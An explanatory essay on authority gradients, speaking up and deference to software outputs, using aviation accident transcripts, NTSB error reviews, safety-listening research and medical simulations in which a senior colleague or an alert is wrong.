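# Authority gradients, speaking up and deference to algorithms

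## What an authority gradient is and how a machine's output can come to have authority

An authority gradient is the perceived difference in authority between people who work together, such as a captain and a first officer or a surgeon and a medical student. The gradient is steep when the junior finds it hard to question the senior, which is dangerous when the senior is making a mistake that the junior can see. The term comes from aviation, where researchers have worked on the problem since the 1970s, and medicine later borrowed the term and much of the training. Staff in many workplaces now also act on machine outputs, which are the scores, alerts, recommendations and records that software produces. Some of these are wrong too. Whether the older research helps here depends on where a machine output gets its authority, which comes only partly from the software.

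### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Hart was still listening to the ambulance report when a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment is critical. The charge nurse, who directs the shift's other nurses, told Hart to take the woman to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

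Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing to clear fluid, and he warned that the usual large volume might overload her body and collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction. Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case beyond saying that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff. Nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The woman may well have had sepsis, so the alert may have been right. But if Hart read the catheter correctly, the standard treatment that the protocol attached to the alert was wrong for this patient.

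Hart refused an order from the charge nurse, who had a written protocol to point to. Scientific American describes this as rejecting "a digital verdict", but the software had given no order. Had the same flag appeared on a screen with no protocol attached, Hart could have treated it as one piece of information, weighed it against the catheter and moved on. There is still a good reason for the protocol. Sepsis kills quickly, and inviting every nurse to reconsider every alert would lose some of the speed that makes the alerts useful.

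### The terms and where they come from

Hart was speaking up, which means raising a concern, doubt or correction with someone who can act on it. Researchers also call this voice, or safety voice when the concern is physical harm. The idea grew out of management research on why employees offer or withhold their views. Silence here means having a concern and not raising it, so a person who has noticed nothing is not silent in this sense.

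In *Walking the Plank*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) turned that distinction into a two-by-two table of concern (present or absent) and response (voice or silence). They presented laboratory volunteers with an apparent hazard, a walk across a weak wooden plank, and then asked the volunteers whether they had been worried. Those who had kept a concern to themselves worried more about such things as looking like a troublemaker. Those who were silent and unconcerned had seen no problem, and would have felt responsible for raising one. Both groups stayed silent, but they need different remedies. Encouragement to speak does nothing for people who have missed an error, while those who have spotted it but are afraid gain little from practice in spotting errors. The sorting is imperfect because the volunteers were asked about their concern afterwards, when those who had said nothing had a reason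 to remember being calm.

A concern also needs a recipient. Safety listening is how that recipient responds, whether by engaging with the concern, ignoring it or dismissing it. Research on it is scattered, and a review by Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), *Safety listening in organizations*, found 36 terms and definitions for roughly the same concept.

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can ask questions, admit errors and disagree without being punished or humiliated. The management scholar Amy Edmondson gave the idea its present form in a 1999 study of work teams. Power distance, a term from Geert Hofstede's comparisons of national cultures, is the degree to which a group or culture accepts unequal power as normal. An authority gradient exists between particular people, and both their team and their culture can make it steeper or flatter.

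Crew resource management, or CRM, is training in communication, leadership, monitoring and challenge within a crew. After United Airlines 173 ran out of fuel over Portland in 1978, American investigators called for similar training, in which captains would learn participative management and the rest of the crew would learn assertiveness. NASA held a workshop on such training in 1979, and United launched the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. In Europe, KLM had turned Elwyn Edwards's 1972 research into human factors training by the late 1970s, according to *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999). Under CRM, the captain still decides, but after hearing what the others know. Many programmes also teach a challenge protocol, an agreed sequence of words or steps for raising a concern and escalating it if nobody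 answers.

Automation bias, a term from a different literature, means using a machine's output in place of one's own checking, and so following its errors or missing what it leaves out. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in work on pilots and automated cockpits, and experimenters have since studied it in many other settings. It is mainly a failure to notice problems, because the person has usually stopped checking and so has no concern to withhold. Most research on speaking up is about people who have noticed a problem.

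People can develop this habit of mind without a machine. Wachter (2005), in *Low on the Totem Pole*, recalls a fellow intern who failed to prescribe a drug that a heart patient needed. When the senior physician asked why, the intern murmured that the nurse hadn't suggested it. The nurse ranked below him, but he had come to rely on her prompts and did nothing when none came, much as a clinician may do nothing when no alert appears.

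### Fear and belief

The main case in Wachter's article shows how hard it is to separate the motives for deferring. A medical student who was a guest in an operating room for children's heart surgery watched a team member insert a urinary catheter without any sterile preparation. He was surprised, but he was new to the setting, supposed that practice might differ for children, and said nothing. Three days after the operation, the patient had had a fever overnight and her urine had grown a bacterium, *Pseudomonas*. The student then described on the ward round what he had seen. One senior physician told him that families might have overheard, another told him that he should have spoken at the time, and neither thanked him.

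Wachter observes that status in a hospital comes from being "an authority", from being "in authority", or from both, and that a student is neither. The first means knowing more than others, and the second means being able to give orders and make trouble for those who disobey. The student had both reasons to defer, and the article does not establish how much each contributed.

In 1955 the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard had studied the same division experimentally in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They defined normative influence as influence to conform with another's positive expectations, meaning those that are pleasant to meet and unpleasant to disappoint. Fear of ridicule or reprisal and a sense of obligation both fall under it. Informational influence is influence to accept information from another person as evidence about reality.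 Either can occur without the other. People say things they don't believe in order to fit in, and they believe an opponent they have no wish to please.

Their experiment used an easy task, matching the length of a line to one of three others. Each student heard or saw three other people's answers, and on 24 of the 36 trials those answers were unanimous and plainly wrong. Students who sat face to face with the others averaged 7.08 errors in the direction of the group. Students behind partitions, who pressed a button and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel, still averaged 5.92. When the experimenters kept the partitions but offered theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, the average rose to 12.47, and about half of these students mentioned feeling obligated to the others.

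Group pressure matters a great deal, but the students still made many errors when most of it was gone. People who did a similar task alone, in an earlier study by Solomon Asch, averaged well under one error each. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that the students were treating the others' answers as evidence. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because some students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, and some may have feared looking foolish even behind the partitions.

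The experiment also showed that students behind partitions made fewer errors if they privately wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's. A lasting record helped more, with students averaging 1.37 errors when they wrote on an unsigned sheet of paper that nobody would collect and 3.90 when they used an erasable pad.

Research on cockpits has since found both kinds of influence between people of different rank. In 1998 work by Milanovich and colleagues, summarised on the web in Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, student aviators read identical biographies and rated the person labelled as the pilot as more competent, so rank alone made someone seem to know better. A more recent study, described in Psych Safety's *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, points to the other kind. Young first officers took more risk after learning that a captain had chosen to land. The shift was larger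 when they thought the captain more authoritarian, but was barely related to how trustworthy they found the captain. The reported statistics imply fewer than twenty pilots, so the lack of a clear link with trust is only weak evidence that trust played no part.

### What a machine can and cannot do to the person who doubts it

Deutsch and Gerard anticipated that a machine could influence a person's judgment. In their example, someone judges which of two lines is longer, then learns that a measuring instrument they believe from past experience to be infallible gave a different answer. The person may well change their mind. Two people who disagree can influence each other in much the same way, but they wrote that the influence of a "measuring or computing machine" is likely to run only one way and could hardly count as normative "except in the most indirect sense".

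A nurse has no reason to fear offending a sepsis score or being punished by it, but may still believe it, and more readily if the hospital presents it as objective. Deutsch and Gerard proposed, without data to test it, that people give less weight to another's judgement the less certain they are that it is correct. A colleague who frowns or says "I think" gives the listener a reason for doubt that a bare number on a screen does not.

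The Hart case involves the indirect sense. In Wachter's terms, a machine output can be an authority, but only an organisation can put it in authority, by writing a protocol that ties the output to an action and having someone enforce it. Staff can then act on an output they distrust completely, because they fear the charge nurse or the manager who reviews departures from protocol. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, although he estimates that about half are false.

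How an organisation treats people whose doubts prove mistaken matters more here than how it treats those who turn out to be right. Wachter proposes a test in which a ward clerk delays an operation by ten minutes to check that the operating room has called for the right patient, and it has. Does the hospital thank her, or do her colleagues snicker? When he asked an audience of 1,000 at a patient safety conference how many worked somewhere that would pass, about five raised their hands, though this was an informal count and not a survey. The same test applies to a nurse who decides against a sepsis alert, which this literature calls an override, when the alert was right. If the hospital treats that nurse as reckless, the others will learn to follow the alerts whatever they believe.

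### Five steps from an error to its correction

Whether the authority is a captain or a score, several things have to happen before someone else's doubt can correct it:

1. Someone notices the error.
2. That person trusts the doubt enough to think it worth raising.
3. The person says it to someone who can act.
4. The recipient hears it, in the sense of taking it seriously.
5. The action changes in time.

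This sequence expands a model in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021), which runs from threat to concern, voice, listening and averted harm. Noticing and trusting the doubt are separate steps here because the medical student noticed without trusting his doubt. He saw the unsterile catheter but talked himself out of the worry, so on the day he hardly had a concern left to withhold. Hart got through the first three steps but failed at the fourth with the charge nurse. The action changed because a physician happened to be within earshot.

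No single kind of evidence covers the whole sequence. Cockpit recordings preserve what crew members said and how others answered, so they are most useful for studying speech and listening. In transcripts from 172 accidents, Noort and colleagues found that crews had voiced concerns in all but two, which makes it hard to blame accidents in general on a failure to speak. But all of those flights ended in accidents, so the transcripts leave out the crews whose warnings worked. We also can't tell from a recording whether a quiet first officer was afraid or had noticed nothing.

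In simulations, researchers can plant a known error and ask afterwards who saw it. Surveys record what people believe would happen to them if they spoke up, but they are a poor guide to what people do. In the plank experiments, volunteers' reports did not match their observed behaviour and erred towards saying they had spoken up. Trials of CRM and challenge protocols mostly try to change what people say and how others respond. Experiments on wrong machine advice usually test one person at a screen with nobody to tell, so they are informative about noticing and trust but almost useless on speech and listening. Studies that attribute the same advice to either a human or a machine can isolate the effect of the label. Workplace reports can follow a case through all five steps, as with Hart, but they usually give only one side and don't count the cases nobody reported.

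The five steps may not all work the same way when the authority is a machine's output, so each needs to be considered separately. Noticing depends on having something to check the output against. Hart could see the catheter, but a clerk who is given a risk score without the information behind it may have nothing to check. Trusting the doubt depends on whether people believe a machine more or less readily than they believe a senior colleague. Speaking may not change much where a nurse deals with the software through a charge nurse, and may have no counterpart where a person works alone with it. Listening seems to change the most, because a fixed score can't respond to a doubt as a captain can, so the doubt has to go to someone with the power to override the score. Whether the action changes depends on whether the organisation has given anyone nearby that power, and on what happens to the people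 who use it.

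## What accident investigations and cockpit recordings show

Cockpit voice recorders give aviation an unusual record of how people talk to each other while a fatal mistake is under way. They run continuously and keep only the latest sound, typically the last 30 minutes on models from the 1960s onward and the last 120 minutes on modern ones (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025, *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*). After an accident, investigators recover the recording, and in some countries they publish a transcript. The transcripts of United Airlines 173 and Air Florida 90 became standard examples of junior crew members who spoke but failed to get through to the captain.

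### United 173

On 28 December 1978, a United DC-8 was approaching Portland, Oregon, when its crew found signs of a landing gear fault. They circled at low altitude for about an hour while they worked on it and prepared the passengers for an emergency landing. The aircraft then ran out of fuel and crashed about six nautical miles from the airport. Ten of the 189 people aboard died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*.

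A captain, a first officer and a flight engineer, who looked after the fuel and other systems, flew a DC-8. They said little about the fuel during the hold, except once about 38 minutes in, according to *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, an account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. At about that time, the captain asked the engineer to work out the landing weight, assuming another fifteen minutes in the air. "Not enough," the engineer replied. "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." The captain did not cut the hold short. Some twelve minutes later, the engineer told him, "We got about three on the fuel and that's it," meaning 3,000 pounds. The captain said "Okay" and moved on to what the engineer should do with the fuel pumps if the gear collapsed on landing.

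When the first officer said they were losing an engine, the captain asked why. "Fuel," the first officer replied. Soon the captain said they could not reach Troutdale, a smaller airport nearby. "We can't make anything," the first officer answered, and the captain told him to declare an emergency.

US Deadly Events' *1978 — Dec 28, United Airlines flight 173, crash* reproduces the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to the low fuel state and to what his crew told him about it. The board added that the other two flight crew members had failed "either to fully comprehend the criticality of the fuel state" or to communicate their concern successfully. It did not say which, and the engineer's words fit both explanations. He knew the fuel would be low, but he didn't say the engines would stop before they landed.

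### Air Florida 90

Air Florida Flight 90, a Boeing 737, left Washington National Airport on 13 January 1982 after snow delayed it for about an hour and 45 minutes. It took off with snow or ice on the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Air Florida, Inc., Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982). It hit the 14th Street Bridge and went into the Potomac River. Seventy-four of the 79 people aboard died, as did four people on the bridge (NTSB, 2022).

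While the crew waited to take off, the first officer had pointed out the ice hanging from another aircraft. He called de-icing "a losing battle" that gave "a false feeling of security". Later he suggested checking the tops of the wings again, since they had been sitting there for a while. The captain replied, "I think we get to go here in a minute."

The crew had left the engines' anti-ice off. Ice blocked the probes that fed the thrust gauges, so the gauges showed more thrust than the engines were producing. The first officer was flying, and as the aircraft gathered speed he saw something was wrong. "That don't seem right, does it?" he said, and then, "Ah, that's not right." "Yes it is, there's eighty," the captain answered, reading out the airspeed. "Naw, I don't think that's right," the first officer said, and seconds later, "Ah, maybe it is." The captain did not stop the takeoff, and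 the investigators named that failure as one of the causes.

This first officer noticed the problem and spoke about it more than once. He stopped trusting his own doubt after a senior colleague contradicted him, while the gauges were still showing normal thrust.

### How direct the warnings were

Linguists call softened or indirect speech *mitigated speech*. In the late 1990s, the psychologists Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked airline captains and first officers what they would say to the other pilot in a hypothetical situation, such as bad weather ahead. The table below lists the six forms of request they distinguished, from most to least direct, and applies each to a shortage of fuel.

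| Form of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Land now." |
| Crew obligation | "We need to land now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's land now." |
| Query | "When do you want to land?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to land soon." |
| Hint | "The fuel is getting low." |

In answers to a written scenario, captains tended to choose commands and first officers tended to choose hints. The two transcripts fit this pattern. Both of the engineer's warnings on United 173 are hints, because they state a fact and leave the captain to work out what to do. The Air Florida first officer's remarks about ice are also hints. His proposal to check the wings again is a crew suggestion and the most direct request in either set of exchanges, but the captain did not act on it. No junior crew member asked the captain to land or to stop the takeoff in these exchanges.

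The scale grades requests, so it is awkward to apply to a remark such as "that's not right". The first officer stated the problem bluntly but asked for nothing, so his remark counts as a hint however firmly he said it. The grading also involves some hindsight, because when a captain picks up a hint at once, nothing goes wrong and the hint never becomes an example of mitigated speech.

### Errors that nobody caught

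To see how common such failures were, the NTSB examined its files for 1978 to 1990 in *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers* (1994). Airlines flying under the American rules for larger aircraft had 293 accidents in those years, and the board had carried out major investigations of 75. The sample consists of the 37 investigations that named the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. United 173 and Air Florida 90 are among them.

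The board's staff identified 302 errors and sorted them into nine types. Eight were primary errors, such as mishandling the controls, skipping a checklist or making a poor tactical decision. The ninth was a failure to monitor or challenge, in which one crew member did not catch another's primary error. The staff found 70 of these failures in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them. In 53 of the 70, the uncaught error was one that the board had already judged to be a cause of the accident.

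Tactical decision errors were the largest group of unchallenged errors. Of 51 such errors, 28 were recorded as unchallenged, compared with 11 of 73 procedural errors. The share was higher still for errors of situational awareness, such as starting a descent too early, at 13 of 19. The true numbers may be higher, since the staff recorded a failure to challenge only where they had evidence of one. Most of the unchallenged decision errors were omissions, typically a captain's failure to abandon a landing approach when he should have. The board suggested two reasons why a first officer might find this hard to challenge. An omission gives no clear signal that it is time to speak, so it is easy to wait a few more seconds in the hope that the captain will act. Questioning a decision can also look like questioning the captain's authority, which is less of a risk when pointing out a switch in the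 wrong position.

That explanation is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it because they combine two different failures. The board wrote that it could not determine whether crew members had failed to detect an error or had detected it and not challenged it. The 70 failures could therefore include first officers who never saw that an approach was too fast as well as those who saw it and were afraid to say so.

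The captain was flying in more than 80 percent of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights, since pilots usually take turns. First officers may find it harder to correct a captain who is flying, or captains may make worse decisions when they are busy flying. The board drew no conclusion, because it had too few accidents with the first officer flying to make a comparison. United 173 and Air Florida 90 were exceptions, with the first officer flying.

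In 11 of the 15 accidents with the relevant records, the captain and first officer were on their first day of flying together. The board estimated that this was true of about 7 percent of crew days at one airline that supplied comparable figures and about 30 percent at the other. More than half of the first officers were also in their first year in the job. A new first officer flying with an unfamiliar captain may well hesitate to speak up, but may also be slower to recognise that something is wrong. The records on pairing are missing for more than half of the accidents, so even the size of the difference is uncertain.

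### What crews said in 172 accidents

Noort and colleagues gathered 372 transcripts of what crews had said from three online databases, then excluded duplicates, files they could not retrieve and transcripts not in English. That left 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, involving airlines from 42 countries and 11,001 deaths. The analysis used 14,128 conversational turns (everything one person says before somebody else starts) by captains, first officers and flight engineers.

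For each turn, research assistants recorded whether the speaker had raised a potential danger or shown concern. Reading out a checklist did not count. When they found a concern, they scored the response over the next three turns: 2 for immediate action, 1 for verbal agreement, 0 if nobody responded and −1 for disagreement or another negative reply. A crew's average score measured how well it had listened. The researchers used only two transcripts to check whether the assistants agreed on what counted as a concern. Agreement was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

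On average, 14 percent of a crew's turns contained a concern. The two accidents without any were TAM 3054 and Air India 182, which a bomb brought down. But many concerns came too late to help. On a US Air Force flight, the co-pilot remarked "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed, but the crew did not react quickly enough, and 24 people died. The first officer of SAS 751 asked several times to return to the airport, but by then the engines had taken in ice and the crew could not fix them.

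Cr members responded to concerns better than the famous cases suggest. In 82 accidents the coders found only effective listening, and in 33 they found repeated poor listening. Crews that listened poorly also voiced fewer concerns, but differences in listening accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in how much crews spoke up. Noort and colleagues conclude that poor listening discourages people from speaking again. They may be right, but they compared averages over whole transcripts, which can't show whether the poor listening came first.

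Power distance had a clearer connection with speech. The researchers gave each airline the Hofstede score of the country where it was registered. When the score was 50 points higher, about half the scale, the odds that a junior's turn contained a concern were about a third lower. Captains spoke up more at airlines from high power distance countries. National attitudes to rank seem unlikely to stop juniors from noticing danger, so the result for juniors is some evidence that they noticed problems and kept quiet, though training and aircraft also differ between countries. The national score is also a crude measure of any one cockpit, because the researchers did not know the pilots' own nationalities.

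Power distance had no measurable connection with how crews responded when a junior spoke up. Juniors in steeper hierarchies may therefore have held back because of what they expected to happen, rather than because the captain beside them had already rebuffed them.

### The years after CRM

Noort and colleagues also compared accidents before and after 1981, around when crew resource management began. After 1981, listening improved and concerns made up a smaller share of conversation, although the researchers had expected crews to speak up more. Both changes appeared only at airlines from low power distance countries.

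The researchers suggest that people whose colleagues listen don't need to repeat themselves. They also point out that if the training worked, it would have prevented some accidents, so the crews it helped most would be missing from the data. Another possible explanation is that the recordings got longer. A two-hour transcript contains more routine talk than a thirty-minute one, which would lower the share of concerns even if crews raised just as many.

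The paper's statistics for the overall improvement in listening are inconsistent. It reports an F statistic of 1.685, with 1 and 133 degrees of freedom, and a probability below 0.001 that chance would produce such a result. An F that small would ordinarily correspond to a probability of about 0.2, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong. The figures for the paper's finding that crews listened less to juniors than to captains have the same kind of mismatch. A separate test with consistent figures supports the narrower claim that listening improved over time at low power distance airlines.

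The comparison is consistent with CRM having worked better where junior crew members already found it easier to question a captain, but it can't isolate the effect of the training. Airlines adopted CRM at different times, so 1981 is only a rough dividing line, and cockpits changed in other ways over the same decades.

### Why the two counts do not conflict

The NTSB found uncaught errors in 31 of 37 accidents, while Noort and colleagues found voiced concerns in 170 of 172. Both findings can be right because the two groups counted different things. The NTSB's staff checked whether a colleague had caught each error. For each accident, Noort's coders checked whether anyone on the flight crew, including the captain, had raised any danger at any point. A crew could therefore raise concerns about ice, a warning light and other traffic without anyone questioning the decision to land.

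United 173 has been used to illustrate both a failure to challenge and speaking up. The NTSB's example of a failure to challenge is a case matching United 173, in which the captain did not relate his remaining fuel to time and distance and the first officer did not express his concern "in a timely manner". Noort and colleagues use the same flight as an example of speaking up. They count "We can't make anything", said when the engines were already failing, as a voiced concern. They count the captain's order to declare an emergency as immediate action, which earns the highest score for listening.

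Noort and colleagues argue that researchers have been wrong to treat silence as the central problem. Their data show that total silence is rare in accidents, but not that crews usually challenged the particular mistake that killed them. The NTSB's study suggests that crews often did not challenge it.

Both studies sampled only accidents, so neither can show how often a challenge prevents one. Suppose that crews make 100 dangerous errors and someone challenges 90 of them. If nine in ten challenges succeed, nine of those flights still crash. If nine of the ten unchallenged errors also end in a crash, investigators will have 18 accidents to study, and half will contain a challenge. In those 18 accidents, speaking up would look useless, even though it cut the risk of a crash from 90 percent to 10 percent. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to know how often crews challenge errors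 on flights that land safely, but airlines closely guard the recordings of those flights.

### How people respond to a concern

Pandolfo and colleagues partly filled this gap by adding near misses. They studied 45 incidents, of which 15 involved deaths, 15 involved damage to an aircraft but no deaths, and 15 involved neither. They included air traffic controllers as well as crews, and sorted the responses to 172 voiced concerns into six kinds.

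| Response | What the listener does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing | Acts on the concern | Virgin Australia 669 stops its takeoff when the controller warns that it is on the wrong runway |
| Declining | Considers the request and refuses it | The captain of US Airways 1549, without engine thrust, turns down a runway he can't reach |
| Questioning | Asks for more information | A controller asks Transair 810, which has lost an engine, whether it can see the airport |
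| Elaborating | Adds to what is known | The crew of UPS 1307 discuss where a burning smell is coming from |
| Dismissing | Ignores the concern or brushes it aside | The captain of Kalitta 808 meets a warning about airspeed by asking where a strobe light is |
| Token listening | Agrees aloud but does not act | A South African DC-4 confirms a descent to 3,500 feet, stays too high and hits another aircraft |

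The first four count as engaging with the concern, which Pandolfo and colleagues treat as the mark of good listening, whether or not the listener agrees. Noort's earlier scoring ranked disagreement below silence, so the captain of US Airways 1549 would have lost marks for saying "unable", even though he was right. He landed in the Hudson River and everyone survived. People who raise concerns are sometimes mistaken, and a captain who deferred to all of them would introduce new errors.

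A poor response does not always come from arrogance. One pilot seemed to ignore repeated warnings about restricted airspace, but was on a different radio frequency and had not heard them. In their earlier review, Pandolfo and colleagues argue that researchers often attribute poor listening to motives because they rely on surveys and interviews, in which people report how the listening felt.

When a first attempt fails, the speaker can escalate by repeating the concern more forcefully, or someone else can amplify it. In 1999 United 1448 took a wrong turn in thick fog and ended up on the runway where it had just landed. The crew tried to tell the controller, who told them to stand by and cleared another aircraft to take off. That aircraft passed close above them. The controller then cleared US Airways 2998, whose crew refused to move until somebody had worked out what was happening. The controller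 questioned United 1448 properly and established where it was only after that refusal.

These categories can be hard to apply consistently. In *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025), three trained coders independently applied the scheme to 110 further transcripts. Their overall agreement was good, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, but their agreement on which responses were dismissals was only 0.19. One coder found 4 dismissals, another found 6 and the third found 16, while each found about 1,600 instances of implementing. Outright dismissal seems rare in these cockpits and control towers. Hospitals may be different. The paper cites an analysis of the Mid Staffordshire scandal in England, in which the most common response to concerns about patient care was to acknowledge them and do nothing.

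*Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a doctoral thesis, analysed a larger set of 412 incidents and found that engaging with concerns helped crews recover an accurate picture of their situation, and that incidents were then less severe. This fits the case studies, but part of the link may come from the method. In the 45-incident study, the researchers often recognised dismissing and token listening only from what happened next, so a bad outcome made it easier to label the response as bad. The near misses in that study also came from radio recordings, which leave out whatever the pilots said to each other off the air.

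### When the recipient is software

A fixed score or alert can't respond to a concern in any of these ways, just as the pilot on another frequency couldn't respond to the radio calls. Repeating a doubt more bluntly can help when a captain has missed a hint, but it won't change a number on a screen. Amplifying still works if the second person can delay the action, as the crew of US Airways 2998 did by staying where they were.

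Some software lets users reply to its recommendations. It may ask them to type a reason for an override, or answer an objection in fluent sentences. If the recommendation doesn't change and nobody reads the reason, this is token listening. It may be worse than allowing no reply, because people who think they have reported a problem are likely to stop looking for someone else to tell.

When a machine and a human authority conflict, people sometimes follow the human. In 2001 a Japanese air traffic controller meant to tell one airliner to descend but gave the instruction to another, Japan Air Lines 907. The collision-avoidance system on Flight 907 was correctly instructing the crew to climb, but it could only repeat its warning. The crew followed the controller and narrowly missed the other aircraft.

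When an output is wrong, the person who hears a doubt about it may also trust the output. The Air Florida first officer questioned what his instruments showed, and the captain answered by reading out a number from another dial.

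## Simulations in which a senior colleague is wrong

Unlike accident investigators, researchers who run a simulation can choose the error. A *confederate* (an actor, or a colleague who knows the plan) plays the senior role and makes the same mistake in front of every participant. Participants usually believe they are in a training exercise or a study of something else, such as teamwork or personality. Observers then score how each participant responds.

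Some studies record only whether the junior objected. Others use the modified Advocacy-Inquiry Scale, which grades the strength of a challenge up to 6. Advocacy means stating a concern, and inquiry means asking the senior to explain a decision. Isolated questions and suggestions score low, and the highest scores go to juniors who tell the senior outright to stop or who physically step in.

### One operation, two scripts

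Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up*, tested whether a surgeon's remarks before a mistake affect whether students object to it. They taught 55 medical students on a keyhole surgery simulator to burn tissue, which seals the blood vessels, before cutting it. Each student then assisted a senior surgeon in a simulated removal of a fallopian tube. The surgeon encouraged 28 randomly chosen students with scripted lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise the same, including a planned mistake in which the surgeon told the student to cut without burning.

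The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 students spoke up (82 percent), compared with 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30 percent). With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 would be a large effect for a few sentences of conversation. The groups did not differ significantly in personality, sex or level of training.

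At least 82 percent of the encouraged students recognised the mistake. Because the trial assigned students to surgeons at random, a similar share of the discouraged students could presumably have recognised it too, so about half of the discouraged group probably knew enough to object and didn't. This is an inference, since a harsh surgeon may also make students too nervous to think about the steps, or readier to assume that he has his reasons.

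The trial had no group with a neutral surgeon, so it can't show whether the encouraging script raised the rate or the discouraging one lowered it. "Save questions for next time" is also close to an order, so some students may have kept quiet because the surgeon had told them to, rather than because of how they thought he would react.

### When a friendlier setting made little difference

Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, changed the atmosphere of the whole operating room. Their participants were anaesthesia residents (qualified doctors training in the specialty) at two universities in Ontario. The simulated patient was a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused blood. During a crisis, an actor playing a senior anaesthetist told the resident to transfuse blood anyway. The residents believed the actor was a new member of staff they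 would soon be working with.

Actors also played the surgeon and the nurses, and the researchers randomly assigned each resident to a team with either a steep or a flat hierarchy. Team members were scripted to speak to each other formally and impersonally in the steep version, and in an informal, friendly way in the flat version (Wong, 2015, *Using qualitative and mixed methodologies to explore hierarchy in the operating room*).

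The atmosphere had no measurable effect on median scores for the strength of the challenge. In both versions, most residents gave the blood although they knew that the patient had refused it. Experience made more difference. Final-year residents typically challenged the order effectively, while second-year residents typically asked one question or stated one concern and did not press further. In an interview afterwards, a resident who had connected the bag of blood to the drip maintained that he had not really given it, because somebody else had made the decision.

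In *Power and conflict*, Friedman and colleagues (2015) varied only the senior colleague's manner. In their simulation, 34 trainees handled an airway emergency with an actor playing a consultant anaesthetist, who was either strict and exclusive or open and inclusive. The scenario gave each trainee four chances to challenge a clearly wrong decision. The median score was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one. If the consultant's manner made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 times in 100, just above the usual threshold of 5. With so few trainees, the result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that manner doesn't matter. Trainees were weak at challenging even the open consultant.

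The surgeon's script may have had such a large effect, when these manipulations did not, because the surgeon talked about speaking up itself. A resident in a relaxed operating room may still not know whether this anaesthetist welcomes objections. The difference may also be due to the medical students' easier task. They had to question one step that they had practised beforehand, and they could prevent the harm by not moving their hands. The anaesthesia trainees had to turn a senior colleague away from a plan in the middle of an emergency. None of the three studies varied these features separately, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

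A later simulation tested teams of qualified staff. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, Delaloye and colleagues (2020) had an actor playing a senior physician give 48 paediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect order for a heart rhythm drug. Exactly half followed it. Teams were more likely to do so when the actor came across as more hierarchical, but this is only an association because the researchers did not assign the actor's manner at random. An actor may well become more domineering with a team that is already giving way.

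### Students who read out the oxygen level

*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) examined what people say when they object weakly. The 59 participants were training as respiratory therapists or paramedics in Edmonton, Canada. Each came in to help an actor playing a senior doctor, who kept failing to get a breathing tube into a mannequin while its oxygen level fell. The actor had instructions to brush off questions and suggestions. If a student pressed him, he could answer, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here." The researchers counted only a direct challenge, such as telling the doctor to stop.

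Of the 59 students, 38 challenged the doctor and 21 did not, although all of them had practised speaking up in class about two weeks earlier. The researchers judged from the videos that every student had realised the patient was in danger. Those who never challenged the doctor were seldom silent. On average they read out the oxygen level five times and made a suggestion or asked a question four times, compared with three times each for students who went on to challenge him. Their simulations also lasted longer, at about 123 seconds against 77, so both groups made these remarks at about the same rate.

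One student who never challenged the doctor told him that the oxygen was at 74 percent and added, "I think that's a little low." Others stepped towards the bed and back again, or took deep breaths and let them out hard. When the simulation ended, many laughed with relief.

The doctor's claim of responsibility seemed to stop some students at once. All 21 who failed to challenge him had heard it, but so had 28 of the 38 who succeeded. The other ten objected before he could finish making the claim, or even begin. This comparison may overstate the claim's effect, since students who were slower to object had more time to hear it. Two students replied that they were responsible for the patient too.

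For half of the students, the researchers added an actor playing the patient's distressed sister, expecting this extra burden to make challenges rarer. Instead, 25 of 29 students challenged the doctor when the sister was present, compared with 13 of 30 when she was absent. Most of the difference came from the respiratory therapy students, 17 of 20 of whom made a challenge with her there and 6 of 20 without her. Violato and colleagues suggest that she drew the students' attention to the falling oxygen and made it feel urgent. If they are right, some of the apparent deference in her absence was slowness to see how bad things were, and even careful viewing of the videos had not distinguished the two.

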